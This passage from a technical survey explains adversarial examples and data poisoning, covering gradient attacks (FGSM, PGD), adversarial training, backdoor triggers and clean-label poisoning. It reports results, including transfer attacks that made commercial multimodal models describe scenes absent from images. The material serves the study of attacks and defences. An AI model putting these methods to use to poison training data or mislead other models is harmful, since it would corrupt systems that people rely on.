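# Adversarial examples in neural networks and their part in the rise of data poisoning

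## Attacks at test time and attacks at training time

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Research on adversarial examples grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that accurate image-recognition networks make such mistakes. In data poisoning, the attacker instead alters the examples from which a model learns, and the damage appears once the model is in use. Researchers now compute many poisons with the same mathematics as adversarial examples and the same limits on the size of the change. It is less clear how much poisoning research owes to adversarial examples, because the first attacks on training data came several years before 2013.

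### Loss, gradients and the size of a change

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. An image input is a list $x$ of brightness values, three for each pixel of a colour picture. A neural network combines these values, layer by layer, with a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights $\theta$, to compute a probability for every label. It returns the label with the highest probability.

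A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong that answer is when the correct label is $y$. For classifiers, it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss on an image is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives it 1%.

Training means lowering the average loss over a large set of labelled examples. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the training algorithm steps the opposite way:

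$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm, repeats this update many thousands of times, each time on a small random batch of examples.

The same calculation also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$, lists how fast the loss would rise as each brightness value in the image increased, and it takes about as much computation as one training step. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and moves the image in the direction that raises the loss.

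Without some limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different one, so researchers restrict the change $\delta = x' - x$ between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$. They usually measure the size of this change in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single brightness value, and the $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes this budget as standard practice in work on both adversarial examples and poisoning.

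The two measures allow quite different changes to an image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the change has an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.74 could make that same faint change everywhere, or switch three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Neither measure exactly matches what a person can see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the $\ell_\infty$ limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and left fuller notions to later work.

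Three collections of images recur throughout this research:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits, in grey, at 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels each, in 10 classes, with 50,000 images for training.
- ImageNet, in its common form, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Finding a perturbation, and training against it

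An attacker can look for the smallest change that alters the label, or for the most harmful change within a fixed budget. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) argue that the fixed budget is the better test of security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first change that barely works. A fixed budget also gives a clear measure of a model, called robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly after an attack within that budget.

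The cheapest attack of the fixed-budget kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Every brightness value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss changed in a straight line as the image changed, no other perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget could do better. In a neural network the loss surface curves, and the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide some distance away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each:

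$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the length of one step, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest image within the limit. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each pixel value separately. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 (out of 255), the limit is 8, the step is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would make it 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. Mądry and colleagues repeat the search from random points within the limit, so that one unlucky start does not decide the result. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer reverses the sign of the steps, which lowers the loss for that wrong label instead of raising it for the right one.

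PGD is also the working part of the best-known defence, adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds, for each image, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $D$. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current weights, takes one ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and repeats the process with a new batch.

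If the trainer could solve the inner maximization exactly, a small enough final loss would guarantee that no perturbation in $S$ fools the network on those data. But PGD can miss perturbations that fool the network, so robust accuracy measured with PGD is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Even an exact solution would cover only perturbations in $S$. A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 may still fail on larger changes or on other kinds of change.

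All of these formulas assume that the attacker can compute $\nabla_x L$ for the model under attack, which requires its weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Biggio and Roli object that the label "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance, since anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. That is enough information for an attacker to train a substitute, called the crafting model, and use its weights to compute perturbations. The attack is said to transfer if these perturbations also work on the victim's model.

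### Four kinds of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion attacks, which include adversarial examples, change the inputs a trained model receives but leave the model itself unchanged. Poisoning attacks happen during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples. The victim then trains the model as usual, which produces a faulty model without further action by the attacker.

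In availability poisoning, an attacker tries to lower a model's accuracy on all clean inputs until the model is useless. For example, an attacker can send junk mail filled with words from ordinary correspondence, so that a spam filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks the user's real mail. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes this attack on SpamBayes, a filter that uses simple word statistics rather than a neural network. NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals an availability attack because the accuracy falls so far.

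That check is of little use against targeted poisoning, which makes the model err on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest of its behaviour intact. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system recognises one digit when a particular person says it. A bank's telephone line with this fault would work normally for every other customer.

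In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples so that the model errs on later inputs that contain it. Suppose someone adds images of stop signs bearing a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs, to the training data of a driver-assistance system. The trained system reads clean stop signs correctly, but the attacker can cause an error at any junction by putting such a sticker on the stop sign. The attacker doesn't need to choose the victim input beforehand, but must tamper with both the training data and the input.

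In clean-label poisoning, whatever the attacker's goal, every altered training example must still look correctly labelled to a person. An attacker who controls the labels hardly needs any mathematics, and can make a model mistake one face for another by adding copies of the first face under the second person's name. Often, however, somebody else does the labelling. A person who posts photographs on the web has no say in how a company later labels them, and a picture with the wrong name on it is more likely to be removed. In an example from *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), the attacker makes imperceptible changes to a small fraction of the training images without changing their correct labels. A network trained on this data then classifies one unaltered photograph of a parrot as a dog.

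Researchers use "poisoning" and "targeted" in different ways. NIST counts backdoor attacks as a form of poisoning, while Huang and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks that need no access to the input at test time. "Targeted" is easier to misread, because in work on poisoning it normally means that the attacker has chosen the input on which the model should fail, but in work on adversarial examples it means that the attacker has chosen the wrong label the model should give.

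### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who wants to poison a model as effectively as possible has to solve one optimisation problem with another inside it. For availability poisoning, Fowl and colleagues write it this way, with $F(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L\left(F(x;\theta(\delta)), y\right)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\left(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta), y_i\right)$$

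The right-hand side describes the victim's training. The attacker has added a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each training image $x_i$, and the victim unknowingly trains on the perturbed images, producing the weights $\theta(\delta)$. The left-hand side is the attacker's objective, the trained model's loss on clean inputs. For targeted poisoning, only the objective changes, and the attacker looks for perturbations that minimise the loss on one chosen image with respect to a chosen wrong label. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) extends the scheme to backdoors, though a backdoor attacker usually picks the change by a simple rule, such as pasting a patch onto some images, rather than by optimisation.

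Adversarial training is easy to confuse with poisoning because both involve training on perturbed images. It also has two nested problems, but in the opposite order. The trainer solves the outer problem and the attacker the inner one, and the perturbations change at every step to suit the current weights. In poisoning, the attacker chooses the perturbations before training, and they stay fixed. A network trained on poisoned images learns to fit those exact images, whereas adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label throughout a small region around each image.

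The order also decides the cost. The attacker at test time faces a finished model with fixed weights. One gradient takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back, so 20 steps of PGD take 20 such pairs, and the attacker can treat each image separately. The poisoner's perturbations act on the score only through the weights, so by the chain rule the gradient is a product:

$$\frac{d(\text{score})}{d\delta} = \frac{\partial(\text{score})}{\partial\theta} \cdot \frac{d\theta(\delta)}{d\delta}$$

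The first factor is an ordinary gradient on the finished model. The second describes how the final weights would change if a pixel in the training set were slightly brighter. Every training step contributes to it, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The attacker therefore has to carry derivatives back through the whole training run, storing or reconstructing the intermediate weights. This calculation gives a single improvement to the poisons, after which the attacker must train the model again and repeat it. The perturbations also depend on one another, since they all affect the same weights.

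For some simple models, the attacker can replace the inner problem with equations that describe its solution exactly, and so obtain the gradient in closed form. This works for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, because its training problem has a single lowest point. The attacker must still retrain the model after each change. Biggio and Roli report that the same substitution is impractical for deep networks, because it takes too much computation and the resulting gradients are unstable. Huang and colleagues estimate that unrolling the full training run in their own CIFAR-10 set-up would mean differentiating through about 100,000 steps.

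Unlike a white-box attacker at test time, a poisoner must attack a model that does not exist yet, and even unlimited computing power would not remove this problem. The victim's training will start from random weights and take the examples in random order. The attacker knows neither in advance, so a perturbation computed perfectly for one training run may fail in the next. A poisoner therefore depends on transfer almost by definition. In practice, nobody solves the two-level problem exactly for a deep network, and attackers use approximations. Huang and colleagues, for instance, look only two training steps ahead and average the result over 24 networks at different stages of training.

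## What Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a small change that made the network's answer wrong. This contradicted the plausible assumption they were testing, that a network which recognises objects well in new photographs will also give the same answer when a photograph changes by an amount too small to notice. They also reported that such changes can carry over from one network to another, an effect that poisoners rely on.

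### The search for the nearest mistake

The authors start from an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly, choose a wrong label $l$, and look for the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $m$ is the number of brightness values. The last condition keeps every value between black and full brightness, so the result is still an image. The solution is the closest image to $x$ that the network classifies as $l$.

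Solving this exactly is hard. The label jumps from one class to another as the image changes, so it gives a gradient method nothing to follow. The authors replace the condition on the label with the loss for that label, which changes smoothly:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + L(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The loss falls as the network gives more probability to $l$, while the first term charges a price $c$ for every bit of change. If $c$ is high, $r$ stays close to zero and the label does not move. If $c$ is low, the network answers $l$, but the change is larger than it needs to be. The authors therefore repeat the minimisation for different values of $c$ until they find the point where the label flips. (They write that they want the smallest $c$ that works, though in this formula the largest working $c$ gives the smallest change.)

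For each value of $c$ they use box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that keeps each pixel value within its allowed range. It estimates the curvature of the loss surface from the last few gradients and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. If the loss were convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the procedure would find the nearest mistake exactly. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search can miss closer mistakes, and the distances in the paper are upper bounds on the true ones. The method is also slow compared with FGSM, the single-step attack that came later.

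### AlexNet and the digits

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

Their best-known pictures were made using AlexNet, a network that had set a new standard on ImageNet the year before. They printed a random selection of photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, each next to its altered copy. AlexNet labelled every altered copy "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They also altered images so that a car detector built on a much larger network stopped recognising cars. That network had about a billion weights and had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images.

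For careful measurements, they trained six small models on MNIST. Three were linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values for each digit. Two were networks with two hidden layers, and the sixth used an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reconstruct its input. By distorting the images, they could reduce each model's accuracy on its own training set to 0%. The two ordinary networks needed an average distortion of only about 0.06.

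Random noise reduced accuracy far less. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times larger than the adversarial changes, a person could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. So a change's direction matters much more than its size, and following the gradient leads to harmful directions that random sampling almost never finds.

Higher accuracy did not make a model much harder to fool. The linear classifier with the lightest weight decay (a penalty on large weights) got 7.4% of test digits wrong and could be fooled with a distortion of 0.062. The best network got 1.54% wrong and could be fooled with a distortion of 0.065. A much heavier penalty raised the distortion needed to fool a linear classifier to 0.14, but also raised its test error to 20%.

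Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on a mix of ordinary digits and adversarial examples, continually replacing part of the adversarial pool. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for networks of the same size using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they perturbed each layer's outputs and used the results to train the layers above. This was an early form of adversarial training, but its aim was to reduce mistakes on clean digits.

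### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the exact perturbation that fools a network is specific to its training run, as one would expect. They gave the examples they had made for each of the six MNIST models to the other five.

Many of the examples also fooled models they were not made for. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a network with two layers of 100, which made no errors on the clean training images or on images with random noise of 0.1. Examples made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors on the larger one. Examples made for the most heavily penalised linear classifier caused errors of 47% and 48% on the two networks, but their average distortion was 0.14, more than twice that of the examples made for either network. The smaller network's examples caused 21.1% errors on that linear classifier, but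 this is not evidence of transfer, because the classifier already got 21.2% of the clean training images wrong.

All six models had learned from the same images, which might explain what they had in common. For a harder test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half. A had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. Network C had the same layers as A but learned only from the second half. Each network got about 2% of clean test digits wrong. The table gives their errors on test digits distorted to fool one of them, with random noise for comparison.

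| Digits distorted to fool | Average distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| nobody (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| nobody (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

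The smallest distortions that fooled A raised C's error only to 5.9%, a weak effect but more than twice that of noise. Szegedy and colleagues then kept the direction of each perturbation and increased its size from 0.06 to 0.1. (They describe this as a 40% increase, but it is more than 60%.) At the larger size, 43% of A's examples fooled C, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

The jump makes sense because the search stops as soon as the image crosses A's decision boundary, the border between the images A labels correctly and those it does not. C's boundary lies in a slightly different place, so an image that has barely crossed A's will often fall short of C's. A longer step in the same direction crosses both. Sharing a training set does not always help. The original examples made for C, which was trained on the other half of the data, fooled A slightly more often than those made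 for B.

These measurements all come from small networks trained on handwritten digits. None of the networks was convolutional, the type that scans an image with small filters and that had made AlexNet successful. Szegedy and colleagues had only a first impression that convolutional networks behave similarly.

### How much a network can stretch a small change

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a way to measure instability without searching for examples. A layer's Lipschitz constant $L_k$ is the largest factor by which the layer $\phi_k$ can increase the distance between two inputs:

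$$\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k\,\|r\|$$

The factors multiply across layers, so the whole network can stretch a change by at most $L=\prod_k L_k$. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then sets negative results to zero, the factor is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can lengthen any vector, because setting negative values to zero never moves two points further apart. Neither does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

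The bounds for AlexNet's eight layers of weights range from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. Their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the layers that rescale the signal. By this calculation alone, a tiny perturbation might grow by that factor as it passes through the network.

There may be no perturbation that comes near this bound. To reach it, a change would have to lie in the direction that the first layer stretches most, come out in the direction that the second stretches most, and so on through the whole network, without any layer setting part of it to zero. A network with a large bound can therefore still be stable. A small bound, however, limits how much a change to the input can affect the scores. Suppose $L$ is 1 and the network's score for the correct label is 0.5 ahead of every other score. A change of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ can reduce this lead by at most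 $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, so no change smaller than about 0.35 can alter the label. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the bounds during training, and noted that the bounds do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

Later researchers built networks around this idea. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses orthogonal layers, which preserve distances, so the product of the bounds does not grow with depth. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within a given budget changes the answer. On CIFAR-10, one of the paper's networks classifies 81.6% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 42.5% at 108/255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255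 amounts to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, much larger than either budget. Under actual attacks with that pixel limit, the same network classifies only 21.0% of images correctly.

### Rare but everywhere

It was still unclear how a network could do so well on test images if nearly all of them have a misclassified image right beside them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might be like the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two points on the number line, but a point drawn at random is irrational with probability one. Adversarial images might likewise be so improbable that a test set never contains one, and still lie close to virtually every test image. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation and said that they did not understand how often such images occur.

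The comparison with the rational numbers can't be exact. A network's scores change continuously with the input, so if it clearly misclassifies an image, it also misclassifies everything in some small region around that image. That region has some volume, however tiny, while the rational numbers have none. The analogy also doesn't explain why two networks trained on different images make mistakes in overlapping regions.

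### Spam, malware and the security researchers

Computer security researchers had been studying evasion for years. Biggio and Roli trace the first attacks to linear spam filters, and note that by 2013 the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade had become popular. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to test that idea in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Some of these researchers had attacked the training data of support vector machines a year before.

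Their classifier computes a score $g(x)$, which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts with a malicious sample $x^0$ and solves

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \, g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed. This reverses the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed. They fixed the wrong answer and minimised the distance, whereas Biggio and colleagues fix the distance and make the wrong answer as confident as possible. An attack that only just gets past the classifier, they argue, is easy to stop by moving the decision threshold a little. Their algorithm takes a step down the gradient of $g$ and, if it has gone too far from $x^0$, projects the point back onto the edge of the allowed region. PGD later used the same two operations.

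They added a term to the objective, called mimicry, that pulls the sample towards regions where legitimate samples are common. Without it, gradient descent can get stuck far from any training data, where a classifier's score can be flat or arbitrary. In a demonstration on MNIST, the attack altered a handwritten "3" so that the classifier took it for a "7". The changes could total up to 5,000 grey levels across the image and did not need to be invisible. The result looked only faintly like a 7 without mimicry, but like a mixture of the two digits with it.

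The more realistic test concerned malware hidden in PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, 5 to 10 additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The attack worked nearly as well without access to the classifier, when the attacker computed the changes on a substitute trained on 100 files labelled with the target's own answers. This is also transfer, but it is an easier case than transfer between networks trained separately on two halves of MNIST, because the substitute was the same type of classifier as the target and had learned from its answers.

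Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the support vector machines because their score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack hardly moved. Adding the mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow, and the networks then failed as well. A gradient attack can therefore fail because it gets stuck, even when the network is not robust.

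Biggio and Roli later claimed that this paper had the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms. But its digit classifier is a linear support vector machine, and its attacks on nonlinear models use PDF files. The broader claim of an independent discovery holds up well, because the paper includes gradient attacks on neural networks, a limit on the change and a substitute model. It does not show that changes nobody can see defeat the best image classifiers of the day, which is the finding that made the work of Szegedy and colleagues so striking.

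### Test-time robustness in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training still leaves a network defenceless against adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares classifiers under the same attacks. Its standard test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). In late 2020, the leaderboard listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Four published defences scored below 2% under attack, and the best entry scored 65.87%.

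Defenses have improved slowly since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model has 75.28% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, the most robust model has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, compared with 91.0% clean accuracy for the best ordinary classifier. On both datasets, an attacker can still make the most robust listed model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

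Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from comparing different kinds of network. When Bunzel matched each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the defended models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so somebody may have done better since. As with PGD, the listed robust accuracies are only upper bounds.

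Commercial multimodal models, which accept images along with text, are a harder, black-box target. In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues reported in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that the same images could mislead ten of them. They computed the perturbations on three versions of CLIP, an openly available model that matches pictures with captions. The perturbations pushed CLIP's internal representation of one picture towards that of another. When asked to describe one altered image, six of the commercial models described a market scene that was not in it.

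At a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as successful if a language model acting as judge gave the victim model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture a similarity score above 0.5, so the percentages depend on that judge and that threshold. Across six of the models, the rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. Two older attacks transferred far less well, succeeding in only 2.1% and 0.6% of cases at 16/255.

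The altered images also reduced models' accuracy on specific questions about a picture, from an average of 60.7% to 16.1% across six models. More reasoning before the answer did not reliably prevent this. On GPT-5.5, the attack worked slightly more often with high reasoning effort (70%) than with none (64%).

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, reached similar conclusions a month later with GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They covered up parts of each image, recorded how an open model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the parts that affected the description most. Their attack succeeded up to 93% of the time when they built it without querying the victim model, and up to 97% with queries. They kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image quality, above 30 decibels, which allows a root-mean-square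 change of about 3% of the brightness range. This limit is nearly five times the average distortion that fooled AlexNet in 2013, but Szegedy and colleagues had access to AlexNet's weights.

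## The view that networks are too linear

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that networks are too linear, and that linear behaviour with many inputs is enough to produce adversarial examples.

### Many small changes, one large sum

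A linear classifier scores an image $x$ by the weighted sum $w^\top x$ of its $n$ brightness values. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the score becomes

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose that no brightness value may move by more than ε. The attacker gets the largest increase from $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises a value where its weight is positive and lowers it where its weight is negative. Every term in the sum then pushes the same way:

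$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Here $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each value stays the same however large the image is, but the change in the score grows with $n$.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the score moves by about 10.5. If the attacker chooses the signs at random instead, most of the terms cancel and the score typically changes by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.027 when the weights are all the same size. The chosen signs move the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far, which is about 388 times here. This fits the 2013 result that random noise does far less harm than an adversarial change of the same size.

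Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Even sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, work best when designers keep them in their nearly straight middle range. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a perturbation designed for a linear model should also damage a deep network, even though the network is not a single weighted sum.

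### A one-step attack as a test

Near an image $x$, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

This has the same form as the weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation is therefore $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which is FGSM, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. FGSM also tests the linear view, because a single step based on the gradient at the original image would often fail if the loss curved sharply within the budget.

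The method rarely failed. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, gave a photograph with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference between pixel values in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling. The table gives their measurements on smaller images. The softmax classifier is linear except for a last step that turns scores into probabilities. A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear because it responds only to inputs close to a stored template.

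| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence. The same researchers tried to build deep networks from similar units but could not train them well. Every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on its training set. They suspected that the models that are easiest to train are also the easiest to fool.

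A budget of 0.25 is eight times the 8/255 that later became standard, and the changes are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits.

### Why FGSM flattered its own defence

Because FGSM needs only one gradient, it also made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimize the average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM copy, recomputing the copies as the weights changed. A larger maxout network trained this way misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples, down from 89.4%. It also misclassified only 0.78% of clean digits, averaged over five runs. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate on FGSM examples at 86% to 90%.

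The 17.9% error rate was measured against the same attack used in training, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes how such a result can mislead. The training is meant to produce a network that no perturbation within the budget can fool, but it checks only the one that FGSM generates. A network can therefore reach a low training loss without becoming robust, if its loss surface curves so that the gradient at the original image points toward a harmless perturbation. Harmful perturbations remain nearby, but FGSM no longer finds them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, say it explains the apparent robustness of models trained on one-step attacks.

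PGD takes many small steps, so it can often follow the loss where it curves. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD. FGSM also overestimates the robustness of networks trained with PGD. At a budget of 0.3, their MNIST network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM but 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

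Goodfellow and colleagues did not run an iterated attack on their trained network, so the 17.9% error rate does not establish its true robustness. Their transfer results are mixed. Examples made on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the trained one, so the trained network did resist some perturbations that were not based on its own gradient. Examples made on the trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the original, less than half the rate caused by the original's own examples. We would expect this if training had weakened the attack, though perturbations usually become somewhat less effective when transferred.

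These results also show the limits of the linear view. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, PGD could not beat FGSM. According to Mądry and colleagues, the loss is often close enough to linear at small budgets that the two attacks give similar results. At larger budgets, the perturbations that PGD finds are less and less related to the gradient at the original image. Some even point partly against it, so the linear approximation would predict that they lower the loss.

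In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tested the linear approximation on small perturbations. For each MNIST test digit, they used the network's scores and their gradients to predict the smallest perturbation that would change the label. The predictions were accurate for the digits whose labels were easiest to change. Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless reject linearity and high dimension as the cause of adversarial examples. They point instead to the many images on which a network's two highest scores are almost equal, so that a slight perturbation swaps them. In their experiments, the share of images whose labels changed grew almost in proportion to the perturbation size ε for very different models, including linear ones and a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

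Near-ties explain the shape of that curve well, but they don't explain why a change of one or two brightness steps is enough, because that also depends on how fast the scores change as ε grows. In Cubuk and colleagues' formula, this speed is a constant that differs from network to network. The εmn argument is meant to explain it.

### One linear classifier behind many networks

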